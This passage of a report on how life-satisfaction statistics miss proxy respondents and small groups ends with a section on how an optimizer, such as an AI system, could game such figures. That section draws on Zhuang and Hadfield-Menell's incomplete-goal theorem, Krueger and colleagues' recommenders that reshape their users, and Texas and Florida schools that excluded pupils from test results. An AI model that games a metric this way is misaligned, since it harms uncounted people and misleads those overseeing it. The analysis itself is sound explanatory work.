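People with cognitive conditions answered for themselves 45% of the time, compared with 62% for people with no health condition, so they were about a quarter less likely to be asked the wellbeing questions. Age may explain part of this difference, because parents answer for most young people whatever their health. Martin and Geiger's later article, *What do Labour Force Survey proxy responses tell us*, reports that proxies answered for more than 75% of people aged 16 to 24.

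The rule therefore treats a student who was out when the interviewer rang the same as a 20-year-old with a severe intellectual disability. Weighting replaces both with people of similar age, sex and area who answered in person. These people may represent the student well but probably not the disabled person.

### Older Americans with a proxy

In the Health and Retirement Study, the American panel in which satisfaction fell after 65, about 8.2% of participants aged 65 and over answer through a spouse, child or other proxy. Interviewers do not ask proxies about life satisfaction because, as Hudomiet and colleagues explain, it is a subjective concept. But the study records whether someone needed a proxy because of cognitive limitations, and it often has the person's own earlier answer about life satisfaction.

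People who later needed a proxy for cognitive reasons had been only 0.12 points (0.14 standard deviations) less satisfied on the five-point scale than those who went on answering for themselves. Among people aged 85 and over, the gap was 0.21 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

These earlier scores may understate the problem. People gave them about two years before the proxy interview, when they could still answer, and their lives may have got worse since. The scores are also available only for people who answered in the previous round. New proxy cases made up about 3.7% of the people the study reinterviewed, less than half of the 8.2% who have a proxy at any one time. Most of the other people with a proxy had probably gone without a score for longer.

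Cognitive decline does not seem to lower satisfaction much by itself. Hudomiet and colleagues controlled for health and other changes and found that, among people who could still answer in both rounds, a fall from high to low cognitive ability was associated with a statistically insignificant drop of 0.02 points. Losing the ability to do two or more basic daily activities, such as washing or dressing, was associated with a drop of 0.13 points.

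Leaving out the 8.2% who answer through a proxy makes the mean 0.01 points too high if their scores are 0.12 points lower than everyone else's. If their scores are a full point lower, the error is 0.08 points, slightly more than the difference in mean satisfaction between Americans aged 65 and those aged 89.

### How proxy reports differ from people's own answers

Researchers can check a proxy's answer against the person's own only while the person can still answer. Much of the research comparing the two concerns dementia and measures quality of life, which includes health, mood and relationships, rather than a single life satisfaction score.

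Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, combined 96 studies that asked people with dementia and their proxies the same questions. On nearly every questionnaire, proxies rated the person's quality of life lower than the person did. The gap averaged 0.53 standard deviations when proxies gave their own opinion, and 0.25 when they tried to answer as the person would. Gaps of the same relative size in UK life satisfaction would be about 0.9 and 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 10.

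The questionnaires may explain part of the difference between the two instructions. More than half of the results from proxies who tried to give the person's own answers came from versions of DEMQOL, a dementia questionnaire on which proxies, unusually, gave higher ratings than the people themselves. But on all three measures that researchers had used with both instructions, the gap between proxy ratings and people's own ratings was also smaller when proxies tried to answer as the person.

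Relatives rating the wellbeing of someone with dementia tend to compare the person with how they used to be, while people with dementia often compare themselves with their peers. A carer's mood and the strain of caring can also affect the carer's rating, and the gap between the two ratings is wider when dementia is more severe.

Proxies agree more closely with the people they answer for on things they can see, such as mobility, than on emotional wellbeing, and they sometimes fail to recognise pain. A study of 1,330 people with dementia in Europe, *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, found poor agreement both with family and other informal carers at home and with professional carers in institutions. On a scale from 13 to 52, people rated their own quality of life at 33.2 on average, and proxies rated it at 29.8.

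Proxies can also make people seem better off than they are. Martin and Geiger found that proxies in the LFS under-reported some long-term health conditions, particularly less visible ones. A wife may not know how much her husband's back hurts at work, though she would notice if he had to give up his job. Surveys accept proxy reports about health despite such errors.

### Relatives and care staff

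The evidence on whether relatives or staff give higher ratings is mixed. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, pooled ratings for 1,290 residents and found no clear difference between relatives and staff. Many of the same researchers later compared 1,056 pairs of staff and family ratings from 86 English care homes in *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019). The median staff rating was 104 and the median family rating was 101, on a scale from 31 to 124. Relatives were more likely than staff to describe a resident's quality of life as poor.

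Although the medians were close, staff and relatives often disagreed about individual residents. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean that they ranked residents in the same order. A statistics office might get a similar average from either group but a different list of the residents who were doing badly.

Staff also gave higher ratings if they were native English speakers and, more surprisingly, if they worked in homes with fewer staff per resident. Both staff and relatives gave higher ratings to residents with severe dementia. These residents may be less distressed, or they may be less able to say what is wrong.

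### People with intellectual disabilities

These findings may not apply to people with intellectual disabilities. Relatives rate people with dementia so low partly because they compare the person's life now with life before the illness. Parents of someone with a lifelong disability cannot make that comparison, but they may still judge their child's life by what they would want for themselves.

Some people with intellectual disabilities can answer a question about satisfaction if the wording and the scale are simple enough. But they may agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. An interviewer can check for this by asking whether the person is happy and later whether they are sad. Someone who says yes to both may have mixed feelings, or may not have understood the questions. People with the most severe disabilities often cannot speak, so simpler questions do not help them.

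### Simpler questions and supported interviews

Engel and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can still reliably rate their own quality of life. The average participant in the studies they combined had moderate cognitive impairment.

Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, tried a simpler form with 382 people receiving care at home, whose average age was 86. It used four short, easy sentences to ask about their daily mood or satisfaction with life. Nurses' ratings matched their answers better than relatives' ratings did. But the nurses and relatives filled in a different, six-question form, so the study could not show whether they rated people too high or too low.

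The right question for children depends on their age. According to the OECD's *Why and how to measure children's subjective well-being* (2026), most children can judge their lives as a whole from about age 10. Younger children are better at reporting how they feel at the time. Children aged 10 to 12 do better with several questions, fewer answer options and pictures such as smiley faces. From 15, they can answer the same single question as adults. The OECD warns that adults who speak for children may misrepresent their feelings.

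The British headline figure therefore leaves out children aged 10 to 15, even though most of them could answer suitable questions. It is feasible to interview them, as the Crime Survey for England and Wales has done since 2009. A statistics office could publish their results separately, because scores from different questions do not belong in the adult mean.

Some people also need help during the interview. For children, the OECD recommends communicating flexibly and involving trusted adults, and it notes that many surveys have difficulty reaching children with disabilities. A familiar helper can explain a question or interpret a gesture, but respondents who live with their helper may hesitate to say that they are unhappy at home.

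### Observation

If someone cannot answer even a simple question, an observer can record how they behave. QUALID, a scale for late-stage dementia, asks a carer how often in the past week the person smiled, cried, seemed uncomfortable or enjoyed eating. Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia*, used QUALID alongside three other measures in a trial with 726 people in 50 English care homes.

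An observer can tell whether someone is in distress, which is often what a care home most needs to know, but not how satisfied that person is with their life. Someone with advanced dementia may no longer have an opinion on that. A statistics office therefore cannot convert a QUALID score into a life satisfaction rating from 0 to 10 and add it to the national mean. When the observer is a member of staff, the score may also reflect the staff member's own outlook, as other staff ratings seem to.

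### Should proxy reports count?

The main argument against counting proxy reports is that life satisfaction is a person's own judgement, so a relative who answers is reporting something else. Engel and colleagues also treat proxy reports as a supplement to people's own answers, not a replacement. But Martin and Geiger list advantages of proxy reports in the LFS, including a larger sample and better coverage of people who are hard to reach. Hudomiet and colleagues found that leaving out people interviewed through proxies helped to make old age look happier than it was.

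Leaving people out also gives them a score, because the published mean in effect assumes that they are as satisfied as the people who stand in for them. If proxies are the only alternative, counting their reports brings the mean closer to the truth when

proxy error < gap between the missing people and those who stand in for them

Suppose the minority of 60 in the example town cannot answer, and everyone else on the frame does. The mean without the minority is 7.50, which is 0.09 above the true mean of 7.41 for people on the frame. If relatives answer for the minority and rate them 0.9 points too low, the mean is 7.35, or 0.06 too low. Using the relatives' answers is slightly more accurate than leaving the minority out because the relatives' error of 0.9 is smaller than the gap of 1.5 between the minority and the majority.

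Evidence from real surveys is less favourable to proxies. Older Americans who later needed a proxy for cognitive reasons had scored 0.14 standard deviations below those who kept answering for themselves. In the dementia studies, proxy reports were off by 0.25 or 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the kind of report. If that 0.14 gap had stayed the same, leaving people out would have distorted the mean less than including either kind of proxy report.

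But their lives had probably changed. Proxies who give their own opinion would be accurate only if people's satisfaction had fallen by another 0.33 points on the American five-point scale. That is about the combined effect of going from good to poor health (0.22) and losing the ability to do two or more basic daily activities (0.13). For proxies who try to answer as the person would, a further fall of 0.09 points would be enough. A statistical office that uses proxies should therefore ask them to answer as the person would.

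As with coverage bias, an error that stays constant does little harm to trends. In the example town, relatives who always rate the minority 0.9 points too low would report a fall from 5.1 to 4.1 under policy A and a rise to 6.1 under policy B. Both changes are the correct size, whereas a survey that left the minority out would miss both. An error that changes over time can distort trends. If the council paid for carers to take regular breaks, for example, less exhausted relatives might give higher ratings even if the people they care for felt no better.

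Proxy reports are less reliable for measuring the share of people with low satisfaction. Someone whose true score is 5 would be counted in that group if a relative put them at 4. For these reasons, an office would do better to publish proxy reports beside the headline figure than to mix them into it. To estimate the error, it could ask both the person and a relative about the person's satisfaction in a random sample of households. It would still have to assume that relatives make similar errors about people who cannot answer, although the dementia studies suggest that these errors grow as the illness gets worse.

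## Groups too small to appear in the figures

Someone can answer every survey question, count towards the national mean and still belong to a group that has no published figure. Often the survey reached too few members of the group. In other cases the statistics office merged the group with a larger one, withheld its result or never asked the question that would identify it.

### Sampling error in small groups

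For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error for a group's mean is about

1.96 × *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of respondents from the group and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread around the mean. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. With a standard deviation of 2, slightly more than in the UK as a whole, the margins are:

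| Respondents in the group | Margin of error for the mean |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the office would also have to estimate the spread from five answers.

A group that makes up 0.1% of the population supplies about 5 people to a sample of 5,000. To interview 150 of them, the office would need a sample of 150,000, roughly the number of people who gave valid wellbeing answers in the APS each year when it was larger. Even with 150 respondents in each of two years, the margin of error for the change between them would be 0.45 points, so the group's mean could fall twice as much as the British mean has since 2019 without the survey confirming it.

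Counting the people in a small group who have low life satisfaction is even harder. If 10% of the group do, twice the published UK share, a random sample of 20 members will include none of them about one time in eight.

### Crossing categories

The number of groups grows quickly when an office combines characteristics. Five ethnic groups, two categories of disability and the 12 regions and nations of the UK make 120 cells. A sample of 5,000 would average about 42 people per cell. Adding two sexes and five age bands makes 1,200 cells, with an average of about four people in each.

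The smallest cells contain far fewer respondents than those averages. Suppose an ethnic group is 1% of the population, a fifth of its members are disabled, and 4% of those live in a particular region. Disabled members of the group in that region make up 0.008% of the population. A sample of 5,000 will probably include none of them, and a sample of 150,000 will include about 12. Reaching 150 would take nearly 1.9 million respondents.

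Publishing each characteristic separately can miss the people who do worst. Imagine 180 disabled people from the ethnic majority who average 7.2, 80 non-disabled people from a minority who average 7.5, and 20 disabled people from that minority who average 5.0. Disabled people as a whole then average 6.98 and the minority as a whole 7.0, and neither figure gives any hint of the 5.0. (Researchers who train machine-learning models to work well for overlapping groups face the same difficulty.)

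### Merged groups

Statistical offices often deal with small numbers by combining groups. Until 1997, US federal standards put Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders in one category with the much larger Asian population. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes how the government split that category after criticism that its standards did not reflect the country's growing diversity. People of Middle Eastern or North African origin remained part of the White category until the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), the current standard, gave them a category of their own.

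People can also choose "other" themselves when none of the options fits. In the 2020 census, more than 43% of Hispanics either skipped the race question or ticked "some other race", according to Associated Press reporting quoted by Deseret News (2024). The 2024 standard is meant to solve this with a single question on race and ethnicity that allows several answers. But people can combine its seven categories in 127 ways, and many of the resulting groups are tiny, so a statistical office will still have to merge some of them before publishing.

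The new standard may not last. The government has moved the deadline for adopting it to September 2029, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes. NPR (2025) reported that Trump administration officials were considering not using the new categories at all.

The National Youth Tobacco Survey merged groups more drastically in 2025. Its question about sexual orientation had offered seven answers, including "gay or lesbian", "asexual" and "I am not sure or I am questioning". Bouton and Redfield (2026), in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, found that the question now offers two, "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual".

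A poverty rate for a broad category can conceal a much higher rate in a small group within it. SHADAC's *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity (SOGI) Data Collection and Availability* (2026) cites American health survey data in which about 22% of LGBT people live in poverty, compared with 16% of other people. The rate among transgender people is 29.4%. If transgender people were a tenth of the LGBT group, the rate for the rest of the group would be about 21%, close to the combined figure, which is about 7 percentage points below the rate for transgender people.

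### Withheld figures

An office may keep a group separate but not publish its result because it is too unreliable. ONS did this to whole districts when it paused its local wellbeing estimates in 2024. Magda Borkowska made a similar decision in an assessment of the panel study Understanding Society, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Borkowska reports that the panel included 312 people over its first eight rounds whose landlords had evicted them, but makes no estimate for the population because the numbers are small and there is no reliable outside figure to check them against.

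Confidentiality is the other reason for withholding a figure. If a table shows that 100% of the three disabled people in a village have low satisfaction, any neighbour who knows them also knows how each of them answered. Deleting that one figure may not protect them, because readers can sometimes work it out from the rest of the table. For example, if 50 people in a district have low satisfaction, and three ethnic groups account for 30, 18 and 2 of them, a reader can recover a deleted 2 by subtracting 30 and 18 from 50. The office therefore has to delete a second figure too, such as the 18, which removes a larger group from the table.

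Withholding an unreliable figure is often right, since an average based on five people could lead to money being spent in the wrong place. But it does harm when readers take the blank to mean there is no problem. A statistics office can reduce this harm by printing the number of respondents and the reason for the gap.

### Questions that surveys do not ask

Interviewing more people does not help if the survey does not record who belongs to the group. Bouton and Redfield, of the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, count about 360 US federal data collections that dropped at least one measure of sexual orientation or gender identity between January 2025 and January 2026. These include 36 national surveys, as well as health monitoring systems, research projects and administrative forms. Bouton and Redfield consider the count conservative, although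 they inferred 16 of the removals without official confirmation.

Most of the deletions, 338, concerned gender identity. They followed an executive order, issued on the first day of President Trump's second term, that ended federal recognition of transgender, nonbinary and intersex identities. About 60 collections also dropped sexual orientation, which the order did not require. Agencies made 83% of the changes by requesting "non-substantive" amendments, and only 34 changes through the formal process that invites public comment.

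One of these surveys, the Census Bureau's monthly pulse survey, tracked American living conditions almost in real time. In February 2025, the bureau asked for permission to delete questions about gender identity from it, citing the president's order, according to News4JAX's *Census Bureau under Trump seeks permission to delete questions about gender identity* (2025). The Census Project's *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* (2026) describes the result as the loss of frequent data on the health and economic wellbeing of LGBTQ adults in times of crisis. Transgender people can still take the survey, and their answers still count towards the averages, but nobody can separate those answers from everyone else's.

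All the data collections that asked about same-sex partners still do, so gay couples can still be identified in places where single gay people cannot.

In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, a topic that has appeared in some form in every census since 1790. The proposal would also ban a question on sexual orientation, which the census has never asked about directly, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey, a large annual sample survey, and take information from government records.

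Surveys depend on the census for their weights. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports the argument that removing the question would weaken the benchmarks behind most government and private surveys. If a group's share of respondents falls from 2% to 1%, an office with no reliable population total cannot tell whether the group has shrunk or its members have become less likely to respond.

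The proposal is not yet final. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 public comments, and the administration is due to send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027.

### Oversampling and pooling

If the survey does ask the right question, the simplest remedy is to interview more members of the group than its share of the population would produce. Suppose a group is 1% of the population. An ordinary sample of 5,000 includes about 50 of its members and estimates their mean with a margin of error of 0.55 points. If the office interviews 500 of them and 4,500 other people, that margin falls to 0.18. The office then weights the answers so that the group counts for 1% of the total, and the margin for the national mean rises only from 0.055 to 0.058.

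The extra 450 people are hard to find. Understanding Society added two boost samples of ethnic minorities and immigrants, drawn from areas where many of them live. Because these areas tend to be poorer than average, the survey also needs minority families from mostly white suburbs, who come from the ordinary sample and are given larger weights. Despite the boosts, the Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi, and Black groups were each slightly underrepresented by the eighth round. Borkowska attributes this partly to participants dropping out.

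Many small groups are not concentrated in particular neighbourhoods. To find 150 people with a condition that affects one person in a thousand, interviewers would have to screen about 150,000 people, unless a clinic or charity could supply a list. Such a list would again leave out people who never use services.

Pooling several years of data gives analysts more people from small groups without extra interviews. ONS combined three years of APS answers from more than 300,000 adults between 2012 and 2015. Analysts had tended to put everyone aged 75 and over in one group, but What Works Wellbeing's *How the latest personal wellbeing dataset can improve policy making* (2016) explains that the combined data were large enough to examine people aged 90 and over. Panel surveys can also accumulate cases of rare experiences. Understanding Society found 219 children in foster care over eight rounds,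 far more than in any single round.

The drawback of a three-year average is that it shows changes late. If the minority in the example town score 6.0 for two years and 5.0 in the third, after the council adopts policy A, their three-year average is 5.67. The council would see only a third of the fall that year and would have to wait two more years to see the rest.

### Small-area estimation

When even pooled data are too thin, statisticians can borrow information from other groups. They fit a model that predicts a group's mean from known characteristics such as age, income and unemployment, then combine the prediction with the group's own answers. The method is called small-area estimation because its usual subjects are districts, but it works for any small group:

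estimate = *γ* × survey mean + (1 − *γ*) × predicted mean

*γ* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²/*n*)

Here *τ* is the typical distance between a group's true mean and the model's prediction, and *s*²/*n* is the sampling variance of the group's mean. When fewer people answer, *γ* is smaller and the estimate depends more on the model.

Suppose *τ* is 0.5, *s* is 2, and the model predicts a mean of 7.5 for a group whose respondents average 6.0:

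| Respondents | Weight on the group's own answers | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 7.14 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 6.67 |
| 150 | 0.90 | 6.14 |

This improves the estimates for most groups. With 20 respondents each, the typical error across all groups falls from 0.45 points to 0.33. But if 6.0 is this group's true mean, its own typical error rises from 0.45 to 0.71, because the model pulls its estimate towards a prediction that does not fit. If the group's true mean then falls by a full point and the prediction stays the same, the estimate drops by only 0.56.

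The method therefore works worst for the groups that a search for hidden misery most needs to find. A village with contaminated water may have the same ages, incomes and unemployment as its neighbours, so the model will predict the same satisfaction. Including water quality would improve the model, but it may not have been measured. In that case, the office can publish the group's raw mean and sample size beside the modelled estimate, and send interviewers back wherever the mean and the estimate differ widely.

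### Privacy

The more characteristics a statistical office combines, the closer its figures come to describing one person. Detailed questions also take time and may deter people from answering. Under the 2024 American standard, an agency can ask to be excused from collecting detailed racial categories if the benefit would not justify the burden or the added risk to privacy (Office of Management and Budget, 2024).

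A statistics office can collect detailed data without publishing all of it, for example by releasing pooled or rounded figures, or by letting approved researchers analyse the records in a secure setting. This protects people from their neighbours, but not from the government that holds the data. Someone who fears persecution has good reason not to say which group they belong to, so surveys should let people skip that question.

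Some people object to asking about race at all. The Census Bureau (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and calls race an "immaterial" personal characteristic. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond. *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) reports that Americans are divided on whether the government should ask about race.

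Race is relevant to measuring whether people of different races are doing equally well, although it may well be irrelevant to how many seats in Congress a state should have. Dropping the race question may not give anyone more privacy, because the Census Bureau already uses government and other records to assign people a race when it works with administrative data. A voluntary question lets people state their own race, while civil rights advocates told Contreras that relying on those records would let the government decide it for them.

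### Stigma

Published figures can also hurt the people they describe. If a newspaper reports that a small minority is the least satisfied group in the country, readers may blame the minority's culture, and employers may assume that any member they meet is unhappy.

A group's low average is a poor guide to how satisfied any one member is. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with means of 7.5 and 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2 in each, a randomly chosen member of the less satisfied group is more satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the other about 36% of the time. A statistics office can show this overlap by publishing the whole distribution, and can report housing, income and discrimination beside the scores so that readers can consider other explanations.

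The question may also suit some groups better than others. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* (Smith, Frieling and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper, concludes that research on wellbeing still underrepresents certain populations and that existing measures do not capture relational wellbeing well. A community that judges a good life mainly by relationships might therefore look better or worse off than it considers itself. Consulting members before publication could reveal such problems, but giving the group a veto would let its leaders suppress evidence that some members are miserable.

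Leaving a group out of the figures deprives its members of evidence they could use when asking for help, and it does not stop people from having prejudices about them.

### What the UN and the OECD ask for

*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report that the UN Secretary-General commissioned from the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators of progress, including life satisfaction. It calls for data that countries can break down by region, urban or rural location, age, sex, socioeconomic status, income, nationality, country of origin, migratory status, ethnicity, race, and disability. It also calls for data on people who suffer several deprivations at once, since separate averages cannot identify them.

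No ordinary survey could break down its results by all 11 characteristics at once. Even with only two categories for each, there would be 2,048 combinations, or an average of fewer than three people per combination in a sample of 5,000. The expert group accepts that progress will be gradual. It urges governments to invest in better systems for disaggregation, which means publishing separate figures for different groups. It also suggests that mobile phone data, geospatial data and data gathered by citizens could help fill the gaps, subject to privacy safeguards.

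The OECD asks for less in this area. Smith and colleagues propose questions on the neglected aspects of wellbeing, but only for further testing, because there is still little evidence that most of the measures are reliable. The inequality measures in the OECD's main guidelines can show a wide spread of scores even when the data don't record which groups people belong to, but they cannot show who has the lowest scores.

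The expert group's most practical request is a minimum reporting standard that would cost almost nothing to meet. Countries would publish the breakdowns they have and state which ones are "not yet feasible". ONS cites the expert group in its September 2026 bulletin but gives life satisfaction only for adults as a whole and doesn't list the missing groups. In the United States, such a list would now have to include gender identity for hundreds of data collections, because the government deleted the question that had made the breakdown feasible.

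## How an optimizer could exploit these gaps

These gaps distort wellbeing figures even when nobody is trying to influence them, and they do more damage once someone is rewarded for raising the figures. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An optimizer is any agent, such as a public agency or an AI system, that searches for actions that raise a given score. It can raise a published average of life satisfaction by improving people's lives, but it also has easier options.

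### Taking from a small group to benefit a large one

Suppose the example town's council gets extra funding when the published mean rises. With perfect weighting, policy A has the highest published mean (7.53, against 7.47 for B and C), so the council chooses it, even though 100 people lose one point each.

In the sampling frame, the majority outnumber the minority by 15 to 1. If the majority gain 0.2 points, the minority's score could fall from 6.0 almost to 3.0 and the published mean would still rise. This is possible because the mean adds scores across people, and *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) notes that much research on wellbeing policy does the same without justifying it.

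Better coverage would not reliably prevent this, because B leads A only narrowly on a full count. An optimizer comparing thousands of policies is also more likely to find such a trade than a council considering three. A score based on the worst-off group would rule the trade out, but only if the survey reached that group.

### Neglecting people outside the survey

The difference between policies B and C is worth 80 WELLBYs a year to the 40 people outside the sampling frame, or £1.04 million at the Treasury's price, but the published figure includes none of it.

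Suppose B includes an outreach service for these 40 people that costs £300,000 a year. If the council adopts C instead and spends the money on parks, the majority gain an extra 0.01 points each. Choosing C over B then raises the published mean from 7.47 to 7.48 but lowers the true mean from 7.37 to 7.30. Whatever the 40 people need, the council can spend the money elsewhere without lowering its published mean.

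### Changing who is counted

An optimizer can also raise the average without improving anyone's life, by changing who is counted. Suppose the council demolishes the estate where the minority live and moves all 60 of them into hostels that are not on the frame. The published mean rises from 7.41 to 7.50. To get the same increase by helping people, the council would have to raise each minority member's satisfaction by 1.5 points. The published mean would still be 7.50 if the move lowered the minority's score from 6.0 to 4.0, even though the true mean would fall from 7.27 to 7.15.

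An optimizer has a reason to cause the composition effects that deaths and house moves produce by accident. It could also encourage relatives to answer the survey on behalf of people who are struggling, since the British figure excludes those answers.

This can happen without malice or even awareness. The council may notice only that its figure improved after it cleared the estate. If the government then tells other councils to copy those whose figures rose most, the policy will spread even though nobody chose it for its effect on the survey.

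### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an optimizer's goal leaves out some of what people care about. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but can give a robot a goal that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The model makes several assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
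- Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses more of them. Once resources run out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The robot's goal is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest value possible, or without end if there is no highest value.

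The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute a little further, use the freed resources for one the goal includes, and get a higher score.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which the result is a disaster. Optimizing an incomplete goal eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal if and only if, for each level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns guarantee this if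 the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute increases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Because community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first and then falls. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5, but the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and wellbeing, which gives a utility of about 14.1.

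If each group's satisfaction score in the example town is an attribute, the missing attribute is the score of the 40 people outside the frame. The first theorem implies that their score falls to 0 if taking from them always frees something for others. The mean cannot become arbitrarily low because the scale stops at 0. A fall from 4.0 to 0 for these 40 people would reduce the true mean by only 0.16, which a gain of 0.18 for the majority would more than offset. Whether the outcome counts as a disaster therefore depends on how much weight the worst off receive.

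The model's assumptions also make it harsher than most real towns. Treating infections in a hostel protects the neighbours too, so spending on one group can also help another. Real agencies also stop searching long before they reach the extreme.

Two remedies follow from the model. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its goal leaves out, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. In the town, a rule that the 40 people must not become worse off would exclude A and C and leave B. The other is to update the goal regularly, so that it always includes the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. This guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates and never sacrifices an attribute without using the resources for another. If it can destroy things for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.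 Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

Both remedies are hard to apply to people the survey doesn't cover. A council can enforce a ban on harming them only if it knows how they are doing. Updating the goal also assumes that the person in charge can see the whole state of the world at each check, which a government with an incomplete survey cannot do.

### Learners that change their users

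*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a learning system would raise its score by changing the people it serves. The paper simulates a news service whose recommender, a small neural network, is scored on how accurately it predicts which articles users will click. The network can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

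At each step, a user arrived, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. Users interested in the top article became more likely to return, and the others became less likely to. Seeing an article also increased a user's interest in its topic. The recommender therefore affected both who used the service and what they wanted.

The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, in this case 20. Every ten steps, the procedure replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth, then randomly varied settings such as learning speed. A government does something similar when it tells weak councils to copy successful ones.

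Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the user base and users' interests faster. The service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations affected users. But above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, though it changed them less at low accuracy.

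Krueger and colleagues also built two simpler tests. In one, the learner had to predict two numbers whose average was zero, and a bad guess about one number made the other easier to predict later. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this, but those in large populations often did. The scoring rule was the same for both, so checking the rule alone would not have revealed the problem.

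The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between separate copies of the environment, so when a learner makes its users easier to predict, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen with ordinary training, with some exceptions in small populations. It did not work well in the news simulation.

### Schools that kept weak pupils out of the results

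In the 1990s, Texas rated its schools mainly on the share of pupils who passed state exams. The ratings were public, the worst schools risked sanctions, and some of the best received money. From 1994, each school had to reach the required pass rate separately for its White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils, except in groups that were too small.

But the pass rate left out pupils in special education, those who took the test in Spanish, recent arrivals in the district and anyone absent on test day. About a quarter of pupils were exempt in the sample that *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) used to study how schools responded.

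Cullen and Reback compared ethnic groups within the same school. When Hispanic pupils were likely to keep a school from a better rating, their exemption rate was up to 7% higher, or about 2 percentage points. For Black pupils, it was up to 14% higher, or about 4 points. The state had set separate targets so that schools would help every group, but the targets also gave schools the most to gain from exempting pupils in the groups that were furthest behind. Separate wellbeing figures for small groups could have the same side effect if they carried rewards. An agency could no longer hide a group's losses in the national mean, but it would gain more from losing track of the group's least satisfied members.

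Schools also responded to year-to-year changes in their incentives. A strong increase in the benefit of exempting pupils made a school 11% more likely to raise its exemption rate, mainly through special education and absences. Cullen and Reback call the overall amount of gaming moderate. Exemptions are unlikely to explain most of the rise in Texas pass rates, which continued after 1995 while the overall exemption rate fell.

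Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008) found in *Accountability Texas-style* that Texas elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers and that gains on the state exam did not appear on another test with lower stakes. In high schools, tenth-grade scores rose as more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from school. The ratings may not have caused all of this, because Cullen and Reback cite evidence that the trend towards repeating a year was already under way.

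The economist David Figlio found that Florida schools used suspensions to keep low-performing pupils away from tests. Education Week (2006) reports that he examined 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils. Schools always tended to punish low performers more harshly than high performers, but the gap grew substantially around the tests, and only in grades where the results mattered for the school. Because both pupils took part in the same incident, differences in what happened are unlikely to explain this pattern.

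A state spokeswoman replied that excluding low achievers no longer helped, because Florida had based rewards on improvement since 2002. But a school could still gain by excluding the pupils it expected to improve least.

A more direct remedy is a minimum participation rate. The 2001 federal No Child Left Behind Act led states to require schools to test at least 95% of pupils in the relevant grades. A government that rewarded agencies for wellbeing could refuse to count a figure unless enough people in each group had answered the survey.

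Attempts to stop gaming can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. According to The Texas Tribune, federal officials suspected Texas of putting struggling pupils in special education to keep their scores out of the ratings. State and local leaders say the federal government pressed them to reduce the numbers. Low special education enrollment became a target, and thousands of children went without help they needed. *The Texas Special Education Cap* (DeMatthews and Knight, 2019) examines how support for children with disabilities across the state was delayed or denied.

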